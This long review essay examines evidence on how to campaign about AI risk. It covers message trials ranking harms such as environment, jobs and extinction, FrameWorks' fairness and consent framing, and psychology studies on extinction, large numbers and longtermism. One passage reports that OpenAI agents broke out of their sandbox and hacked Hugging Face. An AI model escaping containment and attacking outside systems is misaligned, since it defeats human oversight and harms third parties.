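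Social Change Lab, the British organisation that wrote about a "mobilization gap", ran its planned trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. A member of the lab describes the results in ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*. The team randomly assigned participants to arguments about 11 harms, including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction from superintelligent AI. Arguments about environmental harm increased willingness to act the most. Job losses, which people mention most often without prompting, ranked much lower, and extinction ranked last.

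*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder, gives second-hand results from a lab's trial. On the lab's index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harms to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The founder says the lab preregistered the trial.

Neither account explains how the lab built the index. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab rescaled the results so that the strongest argument got 100. If so, the scores give the relative strength of the arguments but not how much any of them achieved. Suppose that zero on the index represents people who read no argument, and that 20% of them would sign a petition. These two invented sets of results would produce the same scores:

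| Argument | Index score | Signing rate if the best argument adds 10 points | Signing rate if the best argument adds 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental harms | 100 | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Job losses | 58 | 25.8% | 21.2% |
| Harms to relationships | 38 | 23.8% | 20.8% |
| Extinction | 14 | 21.4% | 20.3% |

In the first case, a campaigner who leads with extinction loses many signatures. In the second, the choice of harm hardly matters. If each participant read one argument, about 315 people read each one, and the margin of error on a difference in signing rates would be about plus or minus 7 percentage points. The trial could probably detect the largest gap in the first case but none of the gaps in the second.

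More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. The founder takes this as a sign that the results reflect more than hypothetical answers. It does show that many participants were willing to act, but the total covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show whether people who read about extinction signed more often than people who read about the environment. Signing rates for each argument would be much better evidence than the index, because the index may also count what people said they would do.

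The extinction result matches the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which existential risk also came last. Their ranking had no environmental theme, so it can't confirm which harm comes first. In an online experiment on AI's energy use, Brodeur found that negative environmental messages raised support for regulation, which makes the lab's top result more plausible.

The lab also had some ties to environmental campaigning. Its proposal on Manifund lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the lab's recent funders. The fund has since put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups organising around data centres and AI. Preregistration limits how much a preference for one answer could have influenced the analysis, but the team could still have written a better text about the environment than about extinction.

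News also seems to have affected the answers. The founder reports that anger about child safety rose sharply in participants' open-ended responses during the peak week of the scandal over fake nude images made by Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. Coxon's resignation six months later could likewise have changed the result for extinction.

### Anger and blame

The founder lists three things that moved participants from concern to action: anger, a harm arriving now, and concern for other people, especially those they feel responsible for. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, while fear, which extinction warnings are most likely to produce, did not.

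Although the lab could randomly assign arguments, it couldn't assign anger, so the correlation between anger and signing the petition may overstate the effect of making a calm reader angry. People who already resented technology companies may have been more likely both to feel angry at what they read and to sign.

Of the three factors, anger is the closest to unfairness, blame or lack of consent, though it is not the same as any of them. An earlier Social Change Lab article for Waging Nonviolence (2025) put grievances first among five ingredients of a successful movement and said that people must feel there is an injustice "both significant and shared". If anger does drive action, the frames that name a culprit have an advantage over the expected-value frame.

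But you can't tell from anger alone what a person objects to. Someone can be angry about a data centre because it raises their electricity bill, because the council approved it in secret, or because it hums all night.

The second factor, whether the harm is happening now, counts against extinction messages in general. The founder thinks a hypothetical superintelligence in 2030 fails all three tests. But consent and company-conduct messages are about something companies are already doing. Häggström's passengers could object as soon as the driver speeds towards the drawbridge, before anyone knows whether the car will make it across. Focusing on current conduct might make the danger feel closer, although the trial didn't test this.

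Concern for others doesn't clearly favour any frame. A consent message can mention the reader's family, while an expected-value message can mention their grandchildren, as one of the best-performing messages did in the tests MacAskill cited.

### Fairness, justice and corporate power

The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues, tested moral arguments more directly. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on research with 8,255 Americans. Of these, 7,867 took part in three online experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. The rest took part in interviews, group discussions or a pilot survey.

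In the experiments, participants read one short message or no message, then answered questions about AI. The 32 messages included several that resemble the frames used for extinction:

| Message | Main claim | Closest frame |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Everyone should have what they need to do well, but AI puts private profit above the public interest | Fairness |
| Justice | Everyone deserves impartial treatment, but AI harms communities that have already faced discrimination | Fairness |
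| Rigged system | Big corporations control AI and increase their profits while ignoring the harm | Company conduct, with some fairness |
| Data autonomy | AI uses people's personal data, often without their full knowledge or consent | Consent |
| Collective responsibility | Society has a duty to make sure AI benefits and protects the public | Shared control |

All five messages described harm from biased AI, which they said falls hardest on Black, Brown and low-income communities, and none mentioned extinction. Consent to the use of personal data is also easier to imagine than consent to a risk of death, because a company can ask each person and leave out the data of anyone who refuses.

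The fairness and justice messages shared whole phrases, including "private interests and profits are put above the public's best interests", and both ended with a demand for corporate accountability. If one had done better than the other, the value it appealed to would have been only one possible reason.

In all three experiments, the FrameWorks Institute measured support for policies such as letting citizens sue companies whose AI causes harm, independent audits of training data, and a legal requirement to get permission before using personal data. But the four graphs in its methods supplement show effects only on people's understanding of AI and its biases, not on policy support, and they don't include confidence intervals.

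The appendix with the graphs includes only data that support the institute's recommendations, so it could omit results for other messages whether they were good or bad. The missing results don't prove that those messages had no effect, but the institute would probably have published a large increase in policy support.

 A missing graph is still weak evidence either way.

The experiments may also have been too small to detect modest effects. About 225 people read each message. If people's policy scores typically differ from the average by 20 points on the institute's 100-point scale, the margin of error on a comparison between two groups is nearly 4 points, so an increase of 2 points would usually go undetected. But comparing 32 messages with the control groups on just five outcomes makes 160 tests, and about eight would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no message had any effect.

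The most relevant published comparison is from FrameWorks, which tested two versions of a metaphor. A message saying that AI "echoes" society's biases raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm. The increase was 1.75% relative to people who read nothing, and 6.5% when the message added that the powerful have a lot of control and everyone else has very little. Mentioning power seems to have made the message stronger, but FrameWorks reports no direct test of the difference between the two versions. The outcome was also a belief about bias rather than support for a policy.

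FrameWorks also recommends presenting AI as an issue of social power. It bases this mainly on before-and-after interviews, in which people who read such a message began to suggest systemic solutions, such as data transparency and better regulation of the industry. In one version, participants had just read that "we can hold corporations accountable" and demand that AI serve the public, so some may have been repeating the remedy in the message.

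The research may also be out of date. FrameWorks found that people tended to blame individual bad actors for harm from AI, rather than the companies that made it. By September 2026, about three-quarters of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so the public would now be much more receptive to a message about corporate power.

### News articles and a one-sentence warning

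A longer text had a measurable effect on policy support in a May 2024 experiment. Researchers randomly assigned about 3,000 Americans to read a mock news article about AI's benefits, one about its risks, or just a short definition of AI. Each article was a little over 400 words.

On a seven-point scale, the article about risks lowered support for developing AI further by 0.67 points and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points (p = 0.008). It also raised agreement, by 0.31 points, that scientists should understand all the problems AI might cause before releasing more of it. That statement is close to the demand for proof of safety, which gets strong support in polls. The article about benefits didn't reduce support for regulation.

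The article about risks covered medical errors, lost jobs, surveillance and children who never learn to write, but not extinction. Any of the risks it covered could have caused the effect.

The researchers also screened the groups differently. They removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the comparison group read only the definition and had no article to skim. The comparison group ended up with 1,330 people, and the two article groups with 829 and 877. If careful readers already held different views about regulation, part of the 0.21 points would reflect who stayed in the study.

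Brewer, Wilson and their co-authors had earlier tested a message closer to an extinction warning. Their one-sentence "Pandora's box" message said that AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55% among people who read it, 58% among those who read no argument and 59% among those who read a sentence about social progress. Pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference on their own.

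A single sentence about the end of humanity was therefore associated with a drop of about 3 points in support for AI. The drop is small, but the message was short, gave no reason to believe its claim, and named nobody responsible.

### Data centres and extinction marches

The founder thinks people's behaviour outside surveys confirms Social Change Lab's result. In February 2026, about 300 people came to PauseAI's biggest protest so far, in London. Around the same time, a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and ended the project.

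This contrast isn't a fair comparison, because signing a petition takes a minute and going to a march takes most of a day. ControlAI's petition about extinction has more than 200,000 supporters, over 100 times as many as the one in Pennsylvania, but that comparison is also unfair because ControlAI can collect signatures from anyone online and the Pennsylvania campaign had one small town to draw on. Extinction can look like a hopeless subject or a very popular one depending on which actions an advocate compares.

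| Action | Subject | Who acted | Aim | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania petition | A data centre | Residents of a small town | Stop one project | More than 1,800 signatures |
| Emails to Seattle's city council | Data centres | City residents | A local moratorium | More than 96,000 emails |
| PauseAI march in London | Extinction | Campaign supporters | A pause in AI development | About 300 people |
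| ControlAI's petition | Extinction | Members of the public online | Binding rules from governments | More than 200,000 supporters |
| ControlAI's lobbying | Extinction | British parliamentarians | Public support for AI safety measures | More than 100 parliamentarians |

People who live near a proposed data centre also have something to lose, and they don't need a leaflet to persuade them that the harm is real. Fortune (2025) describes families whose bills had risen and whose children slept in basements wearing headphones because of the noise. An Indiana consumer group found that households in the state paid 17.5% more for utilities in 2025 than in 2024.

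Residents who oppose a data centre also know who can stop it. As ZNetwork points out, the developer needs planning, zoning and water approvals, which local politicians can refuse. Residents can attend the vote. Preventing extinction, by contrast, requires a national law or an international agreement, and one more person at a march makes no visible difference to either.

So the campaigns differ in message, audience, local stakes and chance of success. Moving the same 300 marchers to a town with a planned data centre and giving them a leaflet about electricity bills would change all four. In its Manifund proposal, Social Change Lab listed a related risk, that messages which work in an experiment might not mobilise anyone in the real world.

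The data-centre campaigns still tell us something about moral complaints, because several of their arguments resemble the consent and fairness frames. In a Gallup poll reported by ZNetwork, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% who opposed living near a nuclear power plant. Opponents gave mostly environmental reasons, but they also mentioned the lack of community consent. Fortune's account focuses on the fairness of having the public subsidise infrastructure for some of the world's richest companies.

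Consent mattered a great deal in Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 22,000 people where Meta proposed a huge data centre in 2021. Local officials had negotiated with the company for two years while keeping its name out of the public record. Residents objected to the secrecy and to the size of the project, which would have used at least twice as much electricity as the town. The council approved it anyway. At the next local elections, a party opposed to the data centre won a majority, and by July 2022 Meta had dropped the plan.

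This is a good example of "nobody asked us" working as a political argument. But the residents could also see that they would get little in return for the electricity, and they had a realistic chance of getting a vote on the project. We can't tell from this case how much the secrecy contributed, or whether the same complaint would mobilize people against a danger that isn't tied to a particular place.

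### Where extinction arguments have worked

The best argument for talking openly about extinction is that some audiences have responded to it. The founder wants campaigners to lead with other harms, but credits ControlAI's team of three with persuading more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures.

Parliamentarians are an unusual audience because they can ask questions in a meeting, they already deal with unlikely disasters such as wars and pandemics, and supporting a statement may require little of them. They might have backed the same measures after hearing about cyberattacks or jobs. The founder doesn't report how many parliamentarians heard the argument and declined, so the success rate behind the 100 supporters is unknown. Even so, the result shows that a campaign can win political support while using an explicit extinction message.

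The argument has also drawn people into careers working on the problem. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and this produced recruits who went to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

A survey experiment would almost certainly miss a large effect on very few readers. If an extinction message persuaded one reader in 1,000 to work on the problem full-time and left everyone else unmoved, a sample of 315 readers would include an average of 0.3 people it persuaded, so the message would probably look useless. A message that persuaded 30 of the 315 to sign a petition would look far better, though one committed organiser might achieve more than 30 signatures would.

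Advocates have also taken the argument to court, in a November 2026 lawsuit covered by Scripps News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026). A judge has to consider the argument regardless of how it ranks against others.

Explicit arguments may matter most when the policy is about superintelligence. A person who opposes AI because of its water use has a reason to support efficient cooling, but no particular reason to support a ban on systems smarter than humans. Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that political support for AI regulation doesn't come mainly from safety arguments, and that a movement would have to steer people with very different motives. By contrast, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader base may be the only way for the field to achieve its goals.

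Which of them is right probably depends on the policy. Safety testing and incident reporting can appeal to people with many different worries, and participants in Engagious's dial tests supported such measures whether or not they feared catastrophe. A halt to superintelligence would require people to give up possible benefits for a specific reason, so a coalition that doesn't share that reason could break up when a company offers cheaper electricity or better child safety instead. The founder hopes that fights over narrower harms will lead to rules that also cover extinction, but calls this overlap the least proven part of the argument.

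Messages about extinction can also drive people away. One reader who commented on the founder's post thought the risk was massively overblown and wouldn't join a movement about it, partly because such a movement would help the companies' marketing. The reader would join a movement about the harms AI is visibly causing now.

### Effective messages and accurate ones

Critics often object that message testing selects whatever alarms people, whether or not it is true. None of the experiments on policy support or action scored messages for accuracy, and people can be persuaded to sign by an exaggerated claim as easily as by a careful one.

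The founder recommends continuously testing language against real actions, such as petition clicks and emails to representatives. Suppose a campaign tests 20 headlines about how much water a data centre uses, ranging from a careful estimate to one that is ten times too high, and keeps whichever gets the most clicks. If bigger numbers attract more clicks, the campaign will keep the most exaggerated headline. The founder does want an informed public, and warns that anger can lead to indefensible behaviour. But somebody would have to check the facts separately, because clicks don't measure accuracy.

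The objection needs adjusting for extinction, which came last in these tests despite being the most alarming claim. The tests seem to favour harms that are close, familiar and easy to blame on someone. An advocate who fears extinction most might therefore learn to talk about water instead. Listeners would then be wrong about why the advocate wants AI companies regulated, even though everything the advocate said could be true.

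Testing can also lead to a message that is too reassuring. The FrameWorks Institute recommends describing AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data but "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". Some participants who had said that AI might one day take over seemed calmer after reading this, which FrameWorks considers a benefit because people could then focus on present harms.

But a system doesn't need to be conscious to escape human control. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, the damage didn't depend on whether they were conscious. FrameWorks admits that its definition leaves out technical nuance, and defends it partly by saying that it "proved effective". A campaigner who defended an exaggerated extinction warning by saying that it was effective would deserve the same criticism.

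Giving every group the same checked facts would remove much of the problem, but the frames also contain claims that need checking. "It never asked you" is true of nearly everyone alive. "The owners keep the profits" could be false if a company has promised to share them, and "this company knows about the 5% chance" is false if its leaders believe the risk is much lower. An expected-value message depends most on the 5% estimate.

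## Experiments on extinction, large numbers and future people outside AI

An expected-value message depends on the size of the loss as much as on the 5% chance of it, but none of the AI experiments gave readers a text that multiplied the two. Evidence on the rest of the argument has to come from psychologists who asked people about human extinction in general or about refugees in distant camps, or who had them gamble with small bonuses.

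A message about AI could produce different results from those studies. They rarely present the danger as anyone's fault, and several concern people who would live thousands of years from now, while Hubinger's warning was about the next ten years.

### Whether extinction is uniquely bad

The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the step from peace to 99% dead was the bigger loss. He thought the step from 99% to everyone dead was bigger, because survivors could rebuild civilisation and have descendants for a very long time.

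In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) gave 1,251 British adults a version of this thought experiment. They replaced peace with "no catastrophe" and lowered the death toll to 80% so that recovery would seem plausible. With 8 billion people alive, killing 80% means 6.4 billion deaths, and extinction adds another 1.6 billion. Someone who counts only deaths should therefore find the first 80% four times as bad as the last 20%, but if they also count Bostrom's 10^16 future people, they should find the last 20% more than a million times worse than the first 80%.

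In the control group, 83% ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. The researchers asked only these people which step was worse, and 23% chose the last 20%, meaning that they found extinction *uniquely bad*. Four other groups read altered versions, and the researchers repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans:

| What participants read | British who found extinction uniquely bad | Americans who did |
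|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people (control) | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile and nobody dies | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but if anyone survives, humanity goes on to a very long and much happier future | 77% | 67% |

All the differences from the control group were statistically significant except the American result for sterilisation (p = 0.059).

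Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect what comes afterwards. The zebra and sterilisation results fit this, since both versions make the immediate harm less upsetting. But neglect can't be the whole explanation, because half the British participants and six in ten Americans still thought the first 80% was the bigger loss even after being reminded that extinction would leave "no future for humanity".

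The version with the happy future also included survivors recovering to their original numbers and the loss of all human knowledge and culture, so the happiness may not explain the whole effect. Excluding people who gave an unexpected ranking matters less. If they are all counted as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the British figures fall to 19% in the control group, 39% with the reminder and 67% with the happy future.

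People who work on extinction risk answer very differently. Schubert and colleagues recruited some through an effective altruism newsletter and related groups, and 24 of the 28 who answered the gap question in the control group found extinction uniquely bad. The people most likely to write a longtermist pitch therefore hold a view that about three-quarters of the British public doesn't share.

Campaigners can't say "everyone would die" and expect listeners to think of the lost generations themselves. The message has to describe the future, and describing a wonderful future works much better than describing a long one. This is a problem for campaigners warning about AI, because a company can use the same picture of a world without war or sadness as a reason to build the system.

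Most campaigners don't need to argue that extinction is uniquely bad. In a smaller survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that 78% thought human extinction would be bad, and respondents on average rated the need to prevent it at 6.0 out of 7. A person has to find extinction uniquely bad to rank it far above a disaster that kills 80% of people, but voters rarely face that choice.

The finding about victims should carry over well to AI, because the catastrophe in the control version killed people immediately. If people mostly care about those who die, a warning that AI could kill them within ten years already appeals to that concern. This supports Alexander's advice to start with the danger to the listener.

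### Teaching people to multiply

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, came closest to testing an expected-value message. They first asked 185 Americans how likely human extinction was in the next 100 years, from any cause, and how likely it would have to be to become the top priority for governments and society. The median estimate was 5% and the median threshold was 30%. Among 143 people in China, the figures were 15% and 40%.

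At a threshold of 30%, a danger with an expected toll of just under 2.4 billion deaths would not be the top priority. It seems unlikely that respondents had worked this out, especially given their other answers. In the American sample, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority, but 71% set a threshold above their own estimate of the risk, which implies that it shouldn't be. At least a third of the sample must have given both answers.

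When 251 other Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. It ranked above transport and car crashes.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's thresholds. They asked half of a sample of 1,000 Americans to think first about the risk of a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of one million. The world has about 8,000 times as many people, so judging by expected deaths, someone who would make saving the city the top priority at a 50% risk should do the same for the world at about 0.006%. Thinking about the city first lowered the median threshold for the world from 20% to 9.5%. It had no detectable effect on how people would divide resources between preventing extinction and ordinary issues such as healthcare.

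In another experiment with 568 Americans, half took a 10-to-15-minute lesson on expected value. It explained, for example, why a town might prepare for an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands. Of those who took the lesson, 85% solved at least two of three practice problems, and the researchers told them to use the method in their answers. Their priorities and thresholds were almost identical to those of people who had no lesson.

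The lesson lowered the median estimate of the risk to 5%, compared with 12% without it, so people who had learned to multiply were starting from a smaller probability. Practice with probabilities may have made people more careful about them.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that priorities may be relatively fixed, but their control groups give some reason for doubt. On a scale from −3 (ordinary issues first) to +3 (extinction first), people who hadn't thought about the city averaged +0.54 in one experiment, while people who had no lesson averaged −0.68 in the other experiment two months later. That gap is far larger than the effect of either treatment. The two experiments differed in the order and wording of their questions, and people in the city experiment had just read about a risk that would kill everyone. Perhaps priorities can change a good deal, though not in response to arithmetic.

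These results are discouraging for expected-value messages about AI. The questions covered this century, and many participants could expect to live well into it, so distance in time is a weak explanation for the results. But the lesson taught participants a method and left them to apply it. A message that gave them the result of the multiplication, 400 million, could still do better.

### Large numbers of lives

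Campaigners often hear that people are numb to large numbers. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) is a classic source for this claim. In the study, 54 students played a government official choosing between aid programmes. Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each of these with a roads programme and a jobs programme, but not with each other, and they favoured the small-camp programme more (0.45 against −0.20, on a scale from −6 to +6).

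Most participants knew that both programmes saved the same number of people. When asked directly, 44% still said it was better to save lives in the small camp, 14% preferred the large one and 42% had no preference. The researchers called this *psychophysical numbing*, by analogy with how a lamp's light is less noticeable in a bright room than in a dark one.

The finding has not held up well. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues tried to repeat the first two studies in *Numbing or sensitization?*. FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, classes the overall outcome as mixed. It also lists three failed attempts to repeat the camp study, with the effect running in the opposite direction. Even if the original result is right, it doesn't count against extinction messages, because the students liked saving a large share of the people at risk and preventing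 extinction saves all of them.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues also describe research on how people perceive death tolls in wars. The perceived size of a war grew roughly as the number of deaths raised to the power 0.32, so a war with nine times as many deaths seemed about twice as big. If the formula is stretched absurdly far, a loss of 10^16 lives would seem about 90 times bigger than a loss of 8 billion, though it is more than a million times bigger. Even a factor of 90 would be plenty for an advocate. When the researchers gave the tolls as deaths per day, the power rose to 0.99, which makes perceived size almost exactly proportional to deaths. How much people underestimate the difference between two tolls therefore depends heavily on how a message presents the numbers.

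Studies of charitable giving are just as inconsistent. *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* (2023) reports four studies with 2,045 people in which the amount they were willing to donate did not rise with the size of the group in need. In a fifth study, with 537 people, the answers did depend on the number of people helped. That study used contingent valuation, a survey method for putting a money value on a benefit. An earlier experiment found that people gave about as much for one child as for 20, but when the psychology blog Data Colada repeated it, people gave more for the 20.

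*Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) reports that sympathy may begin to decline as soon as a second person is in danger, but that describing the victims as a single unit reversed the decline. *The elusive power of the individual victim* compared appeals about one victim with appeals about many and found no difference.

Larger numbers seem to have some effect in some settings, but rarely a proportional one. Replacing 8 billion with 10^16 in a message about AI will probably add little. *Frozen by stress* cites research in which reminders of death made people less sensitive to quantity, and a message about extinction is a reminder of death.

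The donation and refugee studies also apply poorly to AI risk because their participants were deciding whether to help strangers, while a reader who believes the warning about AI is among the potential victims, along with their family. A consent message that mentions the family also describes a small group as a unit, and Västfjäll and colleagues' results suggest that people may find such a group easier to care about than billions of separate people.

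### Very small probabilities

An expected-value argument also requires people to tell small probabilities apart. In *Human decision making in black swan situations*, Perfors and Van Dam (2018) tested this with 519 Americans, who each received between 3,000 and 7,000 points, worth 10 cents per thousand. About half chose between a completely safe gamble and one that offered a bigger gain with a tiny chance of losing everything. For the rest, the safer gamble had a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing everything, and the riskier one had a 15 in 10,000 chance.

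When one option was completely safe, slightly more people chose it than the risky one. When both carried a risk, a clear majority took the riskier one for the bigger gain. The number of points people stood to lose made no difference. They seemed to notice whether there was any risk, but not whether it was 1 or 15 in 10,000.

The most anyone could lose was 70 cents, so ignoring the extra risk cost them about a tenth of a cent on average. People might well be more careful with their lives. But if the pattern carries over, it helps Aaronson's argument that AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Someone who accepts that stopping AI also carries a risk of extinction no longer has a completely safe option, and may start comparing the benefits.

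Participants were more cautious when they had to choose one policy for 2,000 rounds. This gives some support to Häggström's point about repeated releases. A message could give the cumulative risk from the next ten models as well as the risk from one.

Another well-known experiment, which suggested that people pay less attention to probability when an outcome is emotional, failed to replicate in Many Labs 2, a project that repeated psychology experiments across many samples. *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001) found that people preferred an unemotional prize when they were certain to get it and an emotional one when the chance was low. If the finding were general, a 1% chance of extinction might frighten people nearly as much as a 10% chance. Many Labs 2 found a very small effect in the opposite direction (d = −0.08, where *d* is the difference between two groups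 in standard deviations and 0.2 is conventionally small), and FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* lists it as a failed replication.

Comparisons may help people judge a low probability better than the number alone. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) gave people the likelihood of a serious accident at a chemical plant and comparisons such as deaths in car accidents. They concluded that people need fairly rich context to judge low probabilities. Nanda's remark about bridges and planes provides that kind of context for AI.

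Most of this research matters only for the version of the argument that resembles Pascal's wager. A 5% risk is 500 times the smaller risk in the points game. People may misjudge 5% too, but they are unlikely to confuse it with zero.

### Attempts to spread longtermism

Since 2022, a group of psychologists including Stylianos Syropoulos, Kyle Fiore Law and Liane Young has measured how many people agree with longtermist claims and tried to increase that number. Their questionnaire includes statements such as "Positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time". People rate each statement from 0 to 100 for four time horizons, from 1,000 to 1,000,000 years ahead.

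*Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support* (Law, Gittle and colleagues, 2025) found that 22.6% of a weighted national sample of 1,000 Americans averaged above 75 for the nearest time horizon and stayed at 75 or more for the others. Far more, between 70% and 87%, backed each of 20 practical proposals for helping future generations. But the researchers had picked the 20 most popular of 50 ideas, and several, such as making polling places easier to reach or requiring officials to retire at age 75, would appeal to people who never think about the distant future.

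Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024), in *Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations*, tested whether MacAskill's arguments for longtermism could persuade people. Some participants read four pages of his book *What We Owe the Future*, others watched ten minutes of one of his lectures, and a comparison group filled in a personality questionnaire. Among 1,033 Americans, the lecture raised agreement with longtermism (d = 0.43) and support for giving future people legal protection (d = 0.30). The book pages raised agreement half as much and had no detectable effect on support for legal protection.

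In a second experiment, 969 participants decided how much of a possible $10 prize to give to a charity that funds work on the long-term future. Both the lecture and the book pages, now followed by a short writing task, raised donations by about 0.2 standard deviations. But only one randomly chosen participant would receive the $10, so giving it all away cost each person about a cent on average. The book pages did not detectably raise agreement with longtermism, so a change of belief may not explain why they raised donations.

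The last experiment had a better comparison, an Oxford philosophy lecture on another topic. MacAskill's lecture raised average agreement from 66 to 71 out of 100. The 844 participants could then earn money for the same charity through the tedious task of searching pages of numbers for particular digits. Both groups signed up for about 3.4 of the 15 pages.

The lecture produced no extra work overall. Syropoulos and colleagues stress an indirect effect, since the lecture raised agreement and people who agreed more did more pages. But that correlation may exist because people who already cared about the future were more willing to work for it.

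Law and colleagues found a similar gap between concern and support for policies. They asked participants to imagine dropping a glass bottle on a forest path where a child would later walk, then argued that it doesn't matter whether the child cuts herself next week or in a century. In an online convenience sample of 975 people, the exercise raised both concern for future generations and support for policies to protect them (d = 0.21 for each). In a national sample of 1,004, concern rose (d = 0.32) but policy support barely changed (d = 0.06, p = 0.31).

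Telling people what others thought seems more promising. Americans underestimated support for the 20 proposals by 28 to 46 percentage points, and in a further experiment, people who saw the real figures became more supportive. An advocate could use AI polls in the same way, though this wouldn't be a moral argument.

A more personal appeal did no better at changing policy views. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,654 American parents to read a factual climate report, an AI-generated letter from an unnamed future person, or one written as if by their own child in the future. Both letters raised empathic concern for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or donations to an environmental charity. Anthropocene's *Climate scientists experiment with connecting people in the present* (2024) describes a study in which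 thinking about future generations did make people more willing to sacrifice for them, though the effect did not appear in men.

### Rejecting the value of future lives, or accepting it and not being moved

These results could mean that people don't value future lives, or that they value them but don't act on it. The glass-bottle exercise and the climate letters suggest the second explanation, since concern rose but policy support mostly didn't. Coleman and colleagues also asked people why extinction would be bad, and failing in our duty to future generations was among the reasons people endorsed most strongly.

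But people can care about harm to future people without seeing a loss if future generations are never born. The child on the forest path will exist whatever the hiker does, and the glass will hurt her. Extinction would prevent most future people from existing, so they would not be there to be hurt.

The public seems lukewarm about that second kind of value. When Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, just above the midpoint. About a quarter of Coleman and colleagues' American participants said that extinction within 100 years would be neither good nor bad. High agreement with longtermist statements therefore doesn't show that people would see it as a loss if Bostrom's 10^16 future lives never came to exist.

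The distinction matters to campaigners because the two groups need different approaches. A vivid story or an easy action might help someone who accepts the value of future lives but isn't moved by it. Someone who sees no loss in people never being born needs another reason to care about AI extinction risk, such as the danger to the 8 billion people already alive or the fact that nobody asked for their consent.

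Longtermist arguments may also have the least effect over the period that AI warnings cover. In Syropoulos and colleagues' first experiment, the lecture clearly raised support for legally protecting people who will live 1,000 or more years from now (d = 0.26 to 0.31). For people living 100 years from now, the effect was smaller and could have been chance (d = 0.13, p = 0.097). The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the result makes sense if most people already want to protect anyone who could be their great-grandchild.

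## What existing studies cannot separate, and how a direct test would work

None of the experiments described so far gave people the same warning about extinction from AI and varied only the moral reason for acting on it. A search of the web and research preprints in December 2026 found no randomised trial comparing consent, fairness and expected-value messages about extinction. A campaign group may have run one without publishing it. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the vast majority of experiments by American political campaigns never become public.

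The published studies mostly compare different harms, or different arguments that the danger is real:

| Study | Harms compared | Moral reasons compared for the same harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Six, from jobs to extinction | None | Which messages people found most and least compelling |
| Travis M. | 16 concerns | None | Rated concern |
| Stone | Several, in five policy messages | None | Slider reactions and ratings |
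| Hoes and Gilardi | Existential and immediate | None | Rated capability, likelihood and impact |
| Social Change Lab | 11, including extinction | None | Willingness to act, including a real petition |
| AI Impacts | One (extinction or disempowerment) | None, but ten arguments that the danger is real | Estimated probability, and how compelling the argument was |
| Wilson | One (catastrophe) | None, but four accounts of the danger | Reported change in concern |
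| Engagious | Much the same in both rounds | None, but two kinds of evidence | Dial reactions and discussion |
| Coleman and colleagues | One (extinction from any cause) | A lesson on expected value against no lesson | Priorities and probability thresholds |
| FrameWorks Institute | One (biased AI) | Fairness, rights, justice and responsibility | Understanding of AI and policy support |

The FrameWorks Institute came closest to the right design, but it tested messages about a harm other than extinction. Two of its messages are nearly identical, except that one makes society responsible for making AI safe for the public and the other makes the government responsible. If people had reacted differently to the two, the obvious explanation would be the change in who is responsible. But the remedy also changed, from "calling for" more transparency to "legally requiring" it.

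### Other things that change with the moral reason

A consent message identifies someone who failed to ask, which gives readers someone to blame, and the usual expected-value message doesn't do this. Suppose 56% of people who read "This company never asked you" support a pause, compared with 52% of people who read "A 5% chance of losing 8 billion people is as bad as 400 million deaths". The 4-point difference could come from the lack of consent or from having a company to blame.

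It would help to test two more messages, "Nobody has asked the public about this risk" and "This company is taking a gamble as bad as 400 million deaths". If both messages that mention the company reach 56% and both that don't stay at 52%, blaming the company explains the whole gap.

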